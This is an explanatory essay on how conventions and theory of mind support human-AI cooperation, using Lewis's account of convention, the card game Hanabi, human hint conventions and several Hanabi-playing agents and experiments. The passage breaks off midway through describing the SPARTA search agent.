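# Conventions and theory of mind in human-AI cooperation: what a machine must understand about how its teammates decide

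## Conventions, theory of mind and the card game Hanabi

Human-AI cooperation is the study of people and machines working towards a shared goal, such as cooking a meal or winning a card game. Partners seldom agree on every move in advance, so they rely on conventions, which are shared habits that let an action convey more than its literal meaning. They also interpret each other's actions by asking why their partner chose them. Philosophers and game theorists had studied both abilities for decades before 2019, when AI researchers proposed using the card game Hanabi to test machines for them.

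### Conventions

The telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Both people wanted to keep talking, but they got a busy signal if both called back and stayed disconnected if both waited. It became customary for the original caller to call back. Almost any other rule, such as having the other person or the older of the two call, would have worked once enough people followed it.

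In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis took this example from his home town and built a general account on cases like it. He starts from the coordination problem, a situation in which people's interests largely coincide but the best action for each depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own action. A coordination problem has at least two equilibria worth aiming for, and the difficulty is getting everyone to aim for the same one.

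The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives about the smallest example possible. Two friends, A and B, want to dine together at Luigi's or Fabio's but can't talk beforehand. Neither cares which restaurant they end up at. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
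| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks that B will choose Luigi's with probability *p*. Luigi's is then worth *p* to A and Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*, so A should go to Luigi's if *p* is above one half. But A has no way to work out *p*, because B's choice depends on B's guess about A, which depends on B's guess about A's guess, and nothing either of them knows about the game distinguishes the two restaurants. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory for picking an equilibrium by reasoning alone. Under that theory, each diner in this game chooses at random with even odds. They therefore meet half the time, for an average payoff of one half, although either restaurant would have given them 1 if they had agreed on it.

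How sure A must be of B depends on the stakes. In one of Lewis's variants, both players get 3 if they both choose the first action and 1 if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first action loses 26 and the other gets nothing. If A thinks B will choose the first action with probability *p*, A does better to choose it only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 0.9. A player who is only fairly confident in their partner therefore does better to choose the second action, even though both would get more if they both chose the first.

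In practice, people break the tie through salience. One option stands out, and each person expects the others to notice it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day without having arranged it, and most answered noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis remarks that the salient option could even be uniquely bad, so long as it is unique in a way that everybody will notice. Precedent is salience that comes from history. If the friends met at Luigi's last week, Luigi's now stands out, and it stands out more each time they successfully meet there again.

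Partners who are very different from each other may draw different rules from the same precedent. Suppose I rang you yesterday and, when the line went dead, I rang back. If you ring me today and the line goes dead again, precedent could mean that I ring back or that the original caller does. Every precedent fits countless rules, and Lewis thinks people get by because they mostly notice the same analogies. The economist Robert Sugden makes a similar argument against models in which players simply learn from past play. To extend a pattern in the same way, he argues, players must already share a sense of which patterns are natural. Other philosophers doubt that salience can explain this much. Margaret Gilbert objects that the fact that an option stands out gives me no reason to choose it unless I can assume that others will. Her objection is fair if salience is supposed to justify a choice by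 reasoning alone, but it doesn't refute Schelling's finding about how people actually choose.

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem. His later, fuller definition adds that some other regularity could have served instead, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States meets the definition. Lewis argues that it is a convention even though police fine people who break it, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do the same regardless of the fines.

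*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account of convention as still arguably the received view among philosophers, but critics have disputed almost every clause of it. Tyler Burge, for example, argues that an isolated people's language would still be conventional even if they believed it was the only possible one. The cases that follow need only a plain version of the account, in which a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, another regularity could have replaced it, and each person follows it because the others do. The last condition excludes people who merely conform. Lewis allows that a child may conform to a language's conventions without having any reason to, but he does not count such a child as a party to them.

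### Theory of mind

The expectations in Lewis's definition are beliefs about other people's minds. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, uses the psychologists' term "theory of mind" for the general ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, aims and reasoning to them. In the paper's everyday example, a driver comes up behind a row of stopped cars and can't see the crossing. She wonders why the other drivers have stopped, concludes that a pedestrian is in the road, and brakes.

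Beliefs of this kind come in orders. "Someone is crossing" is a first-order belief because it is about the world. "The driver in front thinks that someone is crossing" is a second-order belief because it is about another person's first-order belief. Here the approaching driver infers the first belief from the second. If the pedestrian walks on because she trusts that the approaching driver has made this inference, she holds a third-order belief that the approaching driver thinks the stopped drivers think someone is crossing.

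Lewis uses the same ladder to explain how people coordinate. If I expect you to expect me at Luigi's, and I know that you want to meet me and are reasonably sensible, I can replicate your reasoning and conclude that you will go there, so I should too. Repeating this reasoning step by step can turn an expectation of any order into a decision. He doubts that people often hold expectations above about the fourth order, and thinks they seldom need to, because whatever justifies the high ones usually justifies the low ones directly. A settled convention makes most of this reasoning unnecessary, as when drivers keep to the right without working through what oncoming drivers are thinking.

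### Hanabi

Hanabi, designed by Antoine Bauza, is a cooperative card game for two to five players that won the Spiel des Jahres, the leading board-game prize, in 2013. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand but their own. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three, and four cards in a game of four or five. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

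On each turn a player does one of three things.

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand, for instance "your first and third cards are red". This costs one of the eight information tokens that the team shares.
- **Discard a card.** This wins a token back, and the player draws a replacement. Players may discard only when the team has fewer than eight tokens.
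- **Play a card.** If it comes next in its colour's stack, it joins the stack, and a 5 also returns a token. If it doesn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

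A hint's literal content is its meaning under the rules alone, for example that these cards are red and the others in the hand are not. The team has too few hints to spell everything out this way. Bard and colleagues calculate the maximum number of hints in a game. The team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards, leaving 25 to spare. In a two-player game, ten cards are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out. At most two of them can still be played, one on each player's last turn, so at least eight spare cards are never discarded to regain a usable hint token. That leaves at most 17 useful discards. Adding the eight starting tokens and four from completed stacks (completing the fifth ends the game) gives a maximum of 29 hints.

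Each of the 25 wanted cards has two unknowns, colour and rank, and a hint deals with only one of them, so the team has 50 facts to convey in at most 29 hints. It gets all 29 only if it discards every spare card it can. A single hint can cover several cards, so the count isn't a strict proof. But for literal hints to suffice, the average hint would have to settle a fact about nearly two wanted cards before their owner needed to play them. With five players, the maximum is only 22 hints. Bard and colleagues conclude that literal hints cannot supply the colour and rank of every card the team needs to play.

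Players make up for the shortfall with conventions and by inferring each other's reasons. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post that announced the researchers' Hanabi software, gives the simple convention of discarding your oldest card first. Once a team follows it, everyone knows which card each player will discard next, and a teammate who sees a valuable card in that position can use a hint to save it. If no hint comes, the player can infer that the card is probably safe to discard. Another fixed rule would also have told teammates which card was at risk, though perhaps less conveniently, and Lewis's definition of a convention doesn't require the alternatives to be equally good. Experienced players use much more advanced techniques, such as the finesse, a hint that looks like a mistake until a teammate works out what it implies about her own hand.

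### Safe strategies and shared ones

AI researchers describe a player by its policy, the rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in every situation. In chess and other two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent's habits. To see why, write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's payoff when she plays *x* and her opponent plays *y*, and suppose that (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium. Then *y* is the opponent's best reply to *x*, and since his gain is her loss, it is also the reply that hurts her most. Any other reply leaves her with at least *u*(*x*, *y*).

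The players also lose nothing if they have prepared for different equilibria. Let (*x*′, *y*′) be a second equilibrium. Then *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*), because *x* is her best reply to *y*, and *u*(*x*′, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*′), because *y*′ is the reply to *x*′ that minimizes her payoff. The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives *u*(*x*′, *y*′) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*), so all four payoffs are equal.

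None of this carries over to cooperation, as rock-paper-scissors shows. In the ordinary game, a player who throws each hand a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. The Stanford AI Lab describes a friendly version in which two players win only if they throw the same hand. This version has three equilibria, in which both players throw rock, both throw paper or both throw scissors. If one player throws rock and the other throws paper, they get nothing, even though each is following a perfect solution. Hanabi has this problem on a far larger scale, and it also has bad equilibria. Bard and colleagues point to one in which nobody hints on purpose and everybody ignores hints. No single player can improve on that, because giving hints is useless when the others ignore them, and there is nothing useful to learn from players who don't hint on purpose.

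Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* explains that a program's arbitrary private habits do it no harm in Go or chess, but in a partnership game such as bridge, its partner has to be able to understand them.

A score in a cooperative game therefore means little until we know who the partner was. The scores below are invented averages, out of 25, for two imaginary Hanabi agents.

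| Partner | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 24 | 21 |
| An agent from a separate training run | 4 | 20 |
| An unfamiliar person | 6 | 15 |

The first row is self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself as partners. *Convention for One Thought* describes a similar case, in which a single person develops arbitrary habits that coordinate her past and future selves. The second row is cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners that were trained separately. Agent B's score of 20 would count as zero-shot coordination if it came at a first meeting, with no prior agreement. Agent A fails at zero-shot coordination in the same test.

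The third row is an example of ad hoc teamwork, which is cooperation with unfamiliar partners, human or machine, whose way of playing nobody chose in advance. Bard and colleagues suggest letting an agent first watch ten games among its future teammates, so that it has some chance to pick up their habits. Agent A is the better player by the first row but a much worse partner by the other two. Gaps this large occurred in the 2019 experiments, where agents that scored about 23 with their own copies scored only 2 or 3 points in new pairs.

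Hanabi became a standard test because playing well with others seems to require theory of mind in two ways. Lerer, Hu and colleagues, in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, describe these as interpreting what others do and acting so that others can interpret one's own actions informatively. Six years after Hanabi was proposed as a benchmark, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still called smooth coordination between AI agents and people an open problem.

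The claim examined here is that a machine needs these same abilities to cooperate well with people. On this view, the machine must understand conventions for search, which means knowing which conventions its human partner holds and how they guide the partner's search for a move, so that it can predict what the partner will do when it plans. Searching over conventions, which means looking through joint policies for one that scores well when every player follows it, is not enough.

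## How people read a hint, and agents built to read it the same way

Bard and colleagues use one position from a four-player game to explain how people read hints. Alice, Bob, Cathy and Dan move in that order, and it is Alice's turn. The yellow stack has reached 2 and the white stack 1, while the red and blue stacks are empty. Both green 2s are in the discard pile, so the green stack will never get past 1. Alice knows nothing about her own cards, but she can see everyone else's.

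| Player | Cards that matter |
|---|---|
| Bob | A red 1, which is his only red card, and a yellow 1 |
| Cathy | A red 2, which is her only 2, and a blue 1 |
| Dan | Four blue cards |

### A partial hint

Alice wants Bob to play his red 1. If she points out his 1s, the hint will also cover his yellow 1. The yellow stack already has its 1, so playing another would lose the team a life, and Bob wouldn't know which of the two cards was safe. She points out his red card instead.

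From the hint alone, Bob knows only that one of his cards is red and the other three are not. Only a red 1 would be playable, and seven of the deck's ten red cards are not 1s. Bob plays the card anyway, because he considers why Alice mentioned it. She can see what it is, and she spent a token on it that she could have spent on Cathy's blue 1, which Bob can see and the team could use right away. If his red card were a 3 or a 4, she would have had little reason to mention it now, so it is probably a 1. He may also wonder why she named the colour when the rank would have been clearer, and conclude that another of his cards is a 1 that he shouldn't play.

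Cathy and Dan can see the red 1, so they understand the hint at once. They expect Bob to play the card and don't need to use another token on it. Cathy can't follow all of Bob's reasoning, though, because the blue 1 that makes Alice's choice so informative is in her own hand, where she can't see it. Alice had to do the most imagining, because she can see that the card is a 1 but had to work out what the hint would mean to Bob, who can't.

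According to Bard and colleagues, complete beginners point out playable cards in their first game without anyone telling them to, and they confidently play cards that they know only in part. The researchers take this as a sign that theory of mind is central to how people learn Hanabi, although they admit that this is hard to quantify. They are describing how people seem to play and did not run an experiment to test it.

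### The finesse

Alice has an even better move, which is to tell Cathy that she has a 2. This is the finesse.

Cathy's 2 is red, and the team can't play it yet because the red stack is empty. But Cathy can't see the card's colour. If she reads the hint as Bob read his, she will take it as an instruction to play the card, and she will look for a 2 that would fit. The green 2s are gone, the yellow 2 is already on its stack, and the red and blue stacks have no 1s, which leaves only the white 2.

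| Player | What they see | What they believe and infer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob's red 1 and Cathy's red 2 | Cathy will mistake her card for the white 2. Bob will notice and play his red 1 first. |
| Bob | Cathy's red 2, but not his own red 1 | Cathy is about to play a card that doesn't fit. Alice must have known this, so she must be counting on him to play a red 1. |
| Cathy | Bob's red 1, but not the colour of her own 2 | Her 2 is white and she should play it. |
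| Dan | Bob's red 1 and Cathy's red 2 | The hint will work if Bob understands it. |

Bob moves before Cathy. He plays the red 1, although nobody has told him anything about it. Cathy can now play her 2 safely without knowing whether it is red or white, because either would fit. The team has played two cards using one token. Literal hints would have had to convey up to four facts, the colour and rank of each card. But if Bob doesn't realise he should play the red 1, Cathy's red 2 fails, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 2s.

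Cathy's belief that her card is white is first-order, if we count as we did for the drivers' beliefs at the crossing. Bob's prediction of that belief is second-order, and Alice's reliance on Bob to predict it is third-order. When Bob works out that Alice is relying on him, his belief is fourth-order, which is about as high as Lewis thought people often go.

Bard and colleagues argue that Bob could reach his conclusion without any established convention, because it is the only rational explanation of the hint. This slightly overstates the case, because players also use hints to stop a teammate from discarding a valuable card, so Bob has to rule out that Alice only wanted Cathy to keep her 2. His reasoning also doesn't tell him which of his four cards is the red 1. Bard and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the card has to be somewhere predictable, such as the most recently drawn position.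 Bob can therefore infer that he has a red 1 by thinking about why Alice gave the hint, but he needs a shared habit to find it.

### The H-Group's conventions

Experienced players write such habits down. The H-Group is an online community that has played since February 2016. H-Group's *About* explains that members agree on conventions at the start of a game, and began documenting them as the list grew. Newcomers start with *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour to read. A hint (which the group calls a clue) either signals that a card is playable or protects a card from being thrown away, and only one card is the focus of each hint. Players should hint only at cards that the team will eventually play. Telling Bob about his 1s would have broken this rule, because the team has no use for a second yellow 1.

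The finesse rule in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* treats a hint to play a card as a promise that the card is playable. If another card has to go down first, the teammates must supply it. They first play any matching cards that earlier hints have pointed out, from left to right. If none match, they play their other cards from left to right, without knowing what they are, until they have kept the promise. The left-to-right order is a convention in Lewis's sense, because right to left would also work if everyone did it, and nobody could deduce the direction from the rules of the game. The duty to look for a missing card comes instead from thinking about what the person who gave the hint must have intended.

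A convention on the order of play in H-Group's *Part 1* shows the reasoning more clearly. Alice tells Bob that three of his cards are 1s, and he plays one of them successfully. On her next turn, she points out the remaining two 1s again. Bob already knows that both cards are 1s and was going to play them anyway, so the second hint can't be new information about the cards or an instruction to play them. The group concludes that the hint must mean the next 1 he was about to play is bad, so Bob skips it and plays the other one. This inference depends on what Bob would have done without the hint, and on Alice knowing this.

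Bard and colleagues found the same style of explanation in another players' guide, where one player is supposed to ask, "Why did B give that clue?" They treat such passages as further evidence of theory of mind. But a written justification doesn't prove what players think during a game, because one person may invent a convention by reasoning about teammates and everyone else may then memorize it.

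Evan Chen, an experienced member of the H-Group, describes something in between in a blog post about his years with the game. The group requires its conventions to be intuitive and easy to remember, so they usually made sense to him and didn't feel arbitrary. With practice, he could interpret most hints automatically, which left him free to think about what the next player would do if he gave a hint, and what would happen if he discarded and left the hint to someone else. In difficult variants, he and his teammates break their conventions when necessary. They also avoid hints that are brilliant in theory but too confusing for the teammates who must interpret them. Among experts, he writes, choosing a move depends heavily on predicting teammates' future hints, and the group reviews its games move by move to keep everyone's judgement consistent.

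Players also keep track of which conventions their partners know. The H-Group has about 25 levels of conventions, and its *learning path* explains that everyone uses only the basic ones with newcomers. *Tips hanabi*, a strategy guide on Board Game Arena, where strangers meet to play, notes that the site's players have no single set of conventions. It recommends agreeing on one beforehand, since a game in which people mix them is "doomed to fail".

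### The argument in steps

These practices are the basis of an argument about machines.

1. People who work together often can't tell each other literally everything they need to know.
2. They make up the difference with conventions and by asking why a partner chose one action over another.
3. They use the same reasoning to extend, combine and break their conventions, so a list of conventions doesn't settle how they will read every action.
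4. The value of an action depends on how the partner responds to it, so a good partner has to predict that response.
5. A machine can predict people's responses well enough, including in unfamiliar situations, only if it models the reasoning behind them.
6. A machine must therefore model how people reason about conventions in order to cooperate well with them.

The fourth premise follows from the definition of a coordination problem, but the other four are empirical. The number of hints makes the first very plausible for Hanabi, though people who can talk freely while they work may leave much less unsaid. The H-Group's pages and Chen's account support the claims about how people use conventions, at least for keen Hanabi players.

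The fifth premise is the most doubtful because it is about what machines need, which evidence about people cannot establish alone. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017), for instance, described planning with a model of a partner's behaviour, without understanding the partner's reasoning.

### Agents that choose hints by the action they want

In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017), Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba built a two-player agent around the way people read partial hints. They drew on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who described maxims that people follow in conversation, including that remarks should be relevant and should not be ambiguous or obscure. They reasoned that people playing Hanabi will therefore expect a hint to be about something they can do now and to concern the cards it points to.

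The agent chooses a hint in three steps.

1. **Set an aim for each card in the human's hand.** The human should play cards that are playable and discard those that are useless. They may discard a card if another copy is still available, and should keep everything else.
2. **Predict the response to each possible hint.** The agent updates its record of what the human knows, then applies a simple rule. The human will play any card the hint points to if, for all they know, it could be playable. If it can't be playable but could be expendable, they will discard it. They will leave all their other cards alone.
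3. **Compare the response with the aims.** The agent rejects any hint that would make the human play or discard the wrong card. It gives the remaining hints three points for each card the human would play, two for each useless card they would discard and one for each duplicate they would discard. It then gives the hint with the most points.

Suppose the human held Bob's cards, with the stacks as they were in Alice's game. The rule predicts that if the agent told them about their 1s, they would try to play both. One is the useless yellow 1, so the agent rejects that hint. A hint about the red card would lead them to play the red 1, so that hint scores three points. The agent gives the same hint as Alice unless another card in the hand offers something better.

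However, the agent could never give a finesse, even in a version for more players, because Eger and colleagues assume that people act on the cards a hint points to and don't draw conclusions about other cards. In a finesse, Bob has to play a card that nobody has pointed to.

Eger and colleagues made two versions. The "intentional" agent chooses its hints in this way but plays a card only when it is certain the card is playable. The "full" agent also applies the prediction rule to the hints it receives, so if its partner has just pointed out a card that might be playable, it plays that card. They compared both with Osawa's earlier "outer state" agent. Like the intentional agent, it plays only cards it knows to be playable, and it gives hints that add to its partner's knowledge even if they have no immediate use.

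Eger and colleagues first ran 10,000 simulated games for each pairing. The average scores were as follows.

| | Outer state | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer state | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| Intentional | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Full | 6.9 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Two intentional agents do slightly worse together than two copies of the baseline because both give hints as instructions and neither follows them. Two full agents do best because they give and read hints in the same way. The 6.9 arises because the outer state agent sometimes gives a random hint when it has no better move, and the full agent treats it as an instruction.

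Bard and colleagues describe a similar problem with SmartBot, a hand-coded agent that assumes its partners all use its own policy when it interprets their moves. When they don't, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. In both cases, the agent does badly because it interprets its partner's actions while being wrong about how the partner chooses them.

Eger and colleagues then tested the agents with people recruited through social media and board-game forums. 224 participants finished at least one game in a web browser. Each played a first game with a randomly chosen agent, without knowing which, using one of five fixed shuffles of the deck. In that game, 79 people played with the outer state agent, 73 with the intentional agent and 72 with the full agent. Contrary to the published rules, teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had already scored.

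The intentional agent's teams scored higher on average than the baseline's in these first games, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.0001). The full agent's most common scores were slightly higher than the intentional agent's, but many of its teams did much worse. The intentional agent's advantage over the full agent was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0295), while the full agent's advantage over the baseline fell just short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.0715). The paper graphs these scores without stating the averages, so it is hard to tell how many points the better hints added.

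Participants could then keep playing, with a randomly chosen agent each time, and they completed 1,211 games in total. Across all games, the full agent clearly beat the baseline and no longer differed significantly from the intentional agent. Eger and colleagues suggest that players had come to expect intentional behaviour. That is plausible, but people who enjoyed the game were presumably more likely to continue, so the later games may overrepresent them.

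The experiment is good evidence that an agent does better with people when its hints suit the way people read them. But better hints may not account for the whole improvement, because the intentional agent also chose its discards differently from the baseline. Many participants were also keen players, and 148 said they played board or card games very often. Eger and colleagues don't regard this as a limitation, since they wanted to test people who already knew how to play. It matters for the argument about theory of mind, though, because keen players may have read hints as instructions out of habit, without thinking about why the agent gave them.

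The agent also does very little reasoning about minds itself. Its designers thought about what people would infer from a hint and condensed their conclusions into a rule that is the same for every partner. The rule's success supports the premise that a good partner has to predict people's responses. It is much weaker evidence about whether a machine has to model the reasoning behind those responses, because this agent did well with a fixed summary of that reasoning.

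In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) built a Hanabi agent that used implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. People who played with it were 71% more likely to think their partner was human than people who played with an agent that didn't use implicature.

Whether a partner seems human is weaker evidence of cooperation than a score, because a partner might seem human either by communicating well or by making the mistakes people make. The ratings in Eger's survey are also hard to interpret. Participants who rated an agent's play as more intentional also tended to enjoy the game more and to think the agent more skilful. Intentional play may have caused the good opinions, or people who had just had a good game may have rated the agent higher on everything.

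FireFlower, another hand-coded bot in Bard and colleagues' comparison, comes closer to understanding conventions for use in search. Its programmer gave it a set of human-style conventions, and it tracks what they imply about each card. For each possible move, it estimates how likely its partner is to make each reply, then chooses the move with the best expected result. In two-player games with a copy of itself, it averaged 22.56 points and got a perfect score 52.6% of the time. SmartBot averaged slightly more, 22.99 points, but only 29.6% of its games were perfect. FireFlower's conventions might make it a more natural partner for people, but Bard and colleagues tested it only with copies of itself, which held exactly the conventions it attributed to them.

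### Can conventions replace mind-reading?

The main objection to the argument is that once people have a convention, they can simply follow it without thinking about each other's minds, as drivers do when they keep to the right. If cooperation mostly depends on such habits, a machine could learn them without a theory of mind.

HatBot, a bot for five-player Hanabi, is an extreme example. It borrows a trick from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats. Its convention assigns each hand a number from 0 to 7 that stands for a recommended action, such as playing or discarding a particular card. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for her four teammates' hands, divides by 8 and uses her choice of hint to signal the remainder. There are eight kinds of hint, one for each remainder, because she can tell any of the four teammates either a colour or a rank.

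Suppose the four numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 5. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the player giving the hint chooses hint number 7. The teammate whose number is 6 can't see her own hand, but she can see the other three hands and work out that their numbers add up to 9. The only number from 0 to 7 that gives a remainder of 7 when added to 9 is 6, so she knows what to do. The other three teammates can work out their numbers in the same way, so all four learn what to do from one hint, regardless of its literal meaning.

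HatBot averaged 22.56 points in five-player games, and a bot that uses a similar code to convey information about the cards averaged 24.89. The best learning agent in the comparison averaged only 16.80. HatBot's results show that a team doesn't need to ask why anyone gave a hint if all its members have agreed on a good enough code. Bard and colleagues think people could learn HatBot's code too, although they wouldn't find it intuitive. Theory of mind can still help machines learn to play with one another. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) reports that learning agents benefited from reasoning about a limited number of layers of beliefs.

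Agreeing on a code still takes communication. The objection is stronger if conventions can survive, and even arise, without agreement or mind-reading. If the two friends in the earlier example had to choose between Luigi's and Fabio's every week, each could count how often the other had gone to each restaurant. Each would then go to the one with the higher count, or toss a coin if the counts were level.

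In the first week, A goes to Luigi's and B goes to Fabio's. In the second week, each goes where the other went the week before, so they miss each other again. Their tallies are now level, so in the third week they toss coins and have an even chance of meeting. If they both end up at Luigi's, Luigi's is ahead in both tallies, and they will meet there every week after that. If they miss each other, they will swap again in the fourth week and toss coins again in the fifth. They are very likely to settle on one restaurant before long, without either of them ever thinking about what the other is thinking. Their habit solves the problem, and each of them sticks to it because the other does, although the other restaurant would have done just as well.

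In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024), van der Meulen and colleagues used a simulation to explore a similar idea. "Common ground" is information that people share and know that they share. Following Herbert Clark, they argue that people take common ground for granted rather than building it up by repeatedly modelling each other's perspectives, and start to model other people only when something goes wrong. For example, if a car comes towards you on the wrong side of the road, you start to wonder whether its driver knows the rules.

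Their agents played The Game, a cooperative card game, with two players and 98 cards numbered from 2 to 99. The players try to place all the cards on four piles, which run upwards from 1 or downwards from 100, and they can't tell each other what they hold. Skipping too far along a pile may make a partner's card unplayable. Each agent had a few adjustable numbers, including one for how readily it played more than the required two cards in a turn. It did so slightly more readily after its partner played more cards than expected, and slightly less readily after its partner played fewer. It stopped adjusting once its partner's behaviour and its own scores had settled.

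The agents improved until they placed about 87 to 90 cards per game, significantly more than agents that played selfishly. In the successful runs, their scores remained stable after they stopped adjusting to each other. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that common ground had replaced active theory of mind. The result may support the objection even more than they suggest, because the agents never represented a belief or an aim, even in the adjustment phase, which the researchers describe as a simple form of theory of mind. The agents adjusted a few numbers in response to what they saw, which is closer to keeping a tally than to Bob's reasoning about Alice.

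In the same simulation, the shortcut sometimes failed because one agent stopped adjusting while its partner was still changing. Their cooperation then decayed into selfish play slowly, or quickly if both had wrongly assumed that they had common ground. Van der Meulen and colleagues accept that checking whether common ground exists takes theory of mind. They also point out that agents that have stopped modelling each other will never discover that a better joint strategy was available.

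Restaurant choices and The Game are also unusually easy to learn by counting. Sugden argued that people can repeat what worked before only if they know which past cases resemble the present one. One night at Luigi's obviously resembles another. In Hanabi, the same combination of stacks, hands and earlier hints rarely recurs, and Bard and colleagues quote players who think it impossible to write a guide that covers every situation. Bob couldn't tell that this hint was better than one about Cathy's blue 1 by tallying what people did after earlier hints about red cards.

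Players can manage in situations their conventions don't cover. Beginners read partial hints correctly in their first game, when they have no Hanabi conventions. Someone who had never read the H-Group's pages could work out that a repeated hint about 1s must be a warning. When one of Chen's teammates breaks a convention in a difficult variant, the others have to notice and work out why, or they will respond to a hint she didn't mean to give. In all these cases, a partner that only followed the group's rules would misread what was happening.

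How much this matters depends on how often such cases come up. In Chen's experience, a team that makes few mistakes can get a perfect score in the standard game more often than not with little more than the basic conventions. A machine that had learned those conventions and always played with people who used them might seldom need to reason about why its teammates act as they do. It would have much more trouble with a stranger, because it would have to work out which conventions applied from only a few games.

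## Searching for a good convention: the 2019 Hanabi search agent

A team that never plays with strangers can use any code it likes. HatBot's code comes from Cox and colleagues (2015), whose paper *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* adapted it from a puzzle. In the puzzle, five people each wear a red or blue hat. They can see every hat but their own, and they take turns guessing their own colour aloud. If they guess at random, they get 2.5 right on average.

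They do much better if they agree that the first person will say "blue" when she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" when she sees an even number. Suppose she says "red", and the second person sees one blue hat on the three people still to guess. Since she saw an even number, his own hat must be blue. The others can work out their colours in the same way. The last four guesses are certain to be right and the first is right half the time, so the group averages 4.5 correct guesses.

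### A code no newcomer could guess

In Hanabi, each hand corresponds to a hat, and the number of the hand's recommended action corresponds to the hat's colour. The numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding one of them. A fixed list of priorities, starting with playable 5s and then the lowest playable card, determines each hand's number. The player giving the hint divides the total by 8 and signals the remainder. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on her left signals 0 to 3, and a colour hint to one of them signals 4 to 7.

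Suppose the numbers, going round the table, are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so she has to give the third player a colour hint, and she says, "Your second card is blue." The third player sees hands worth 0, 4 and 2, which add up to 6, so her own number must be 0 and she plays her first card. "Your fourth card is white" would have told her the same thing, because it doesn't matter which colour or card the hint names.

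A newcomer in that seat would probably reason as Bob did about his red card and play the blue one. Thinking harder wouldn't help her, because the eight kinds of hint can be matched to the eight remainders in 40,320 equally good ways, and nothing in the game favours the one her teammates chose.

Several players act on each hint, so the advice can go out of date. If two players hold a red 2, both may play it on the same hint, and the second play will fail. Cox and colleagues so have players ignore advice to play once the team has played two cards since the hint, or one card if it has already made two errors. Teams following these rules often make two errors but never a third, and they averaged 23.00 points over a million simulated games.

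A second version of the code conveys facts about the cards instead of advice. For example, if a card has 16 possible identities, the players could divide these into eight pairs, so that a number from 0 to 7 would narrow the card to two possibilities. Players using this version averaged 24.68 points, only 0.19 less than players who cheated by looking at their own cards, who averaged 24.87.

People often settle on whatever stands out, as Schelling's respondents did when they chose to meet at Grand Central Station. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post about a similar bot, gives the example of agreeing to meet a friend at City Hall without choosing a spot in the building. The author would wait at the main entrance.

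Machines that learn by playing with their own copies have no particular reason to prefer the choices people find obvious, such as meeting at a main entrance. Bard and colleagues found that one of their learning agents used colour hints to show that its teammate could probably discard the fourth card. Another agent with a similar score used each colour to point to a different card to play. These agents struggled to find even an arbitrary convention, because a new meaning for a hint helps only if the giver and the receiver adopt it together. About a third of the separate two-player training runs seemed to be stuck below 15 points.

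### How the search agent chooses a move

Lerer and colleagues at Facebook AI found a way to improve a team's existing convention. Their method, SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents), starts from an agreed policy called the blueprint. Programmers may have written the blueprint by hand, or a program may have learned it.

A blueprint has to cover every situation in the game, so it is often only roughly right for the one at hand. The search agent looks for a better move during play. In the simpler version, only one player searches and the others follow the blueprint.

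1. **Agree on the policy.** The blueprint gives one definite action for every situation. All the players know it, and they know which player will search.
2. **List the possible hands.** The agent can't see its own cards, so it lists every hand it could be holding. It gives each one a probability based on how many copies of each card remain, and removes any hand that contradicts a hint's literal content.
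3. **Interpret the partner's action.** For each hand on the list, the agent computes what the blueprint would have had its partner do on seeing that hand. If this differs from what the partner actually did, the agent removes the hand.
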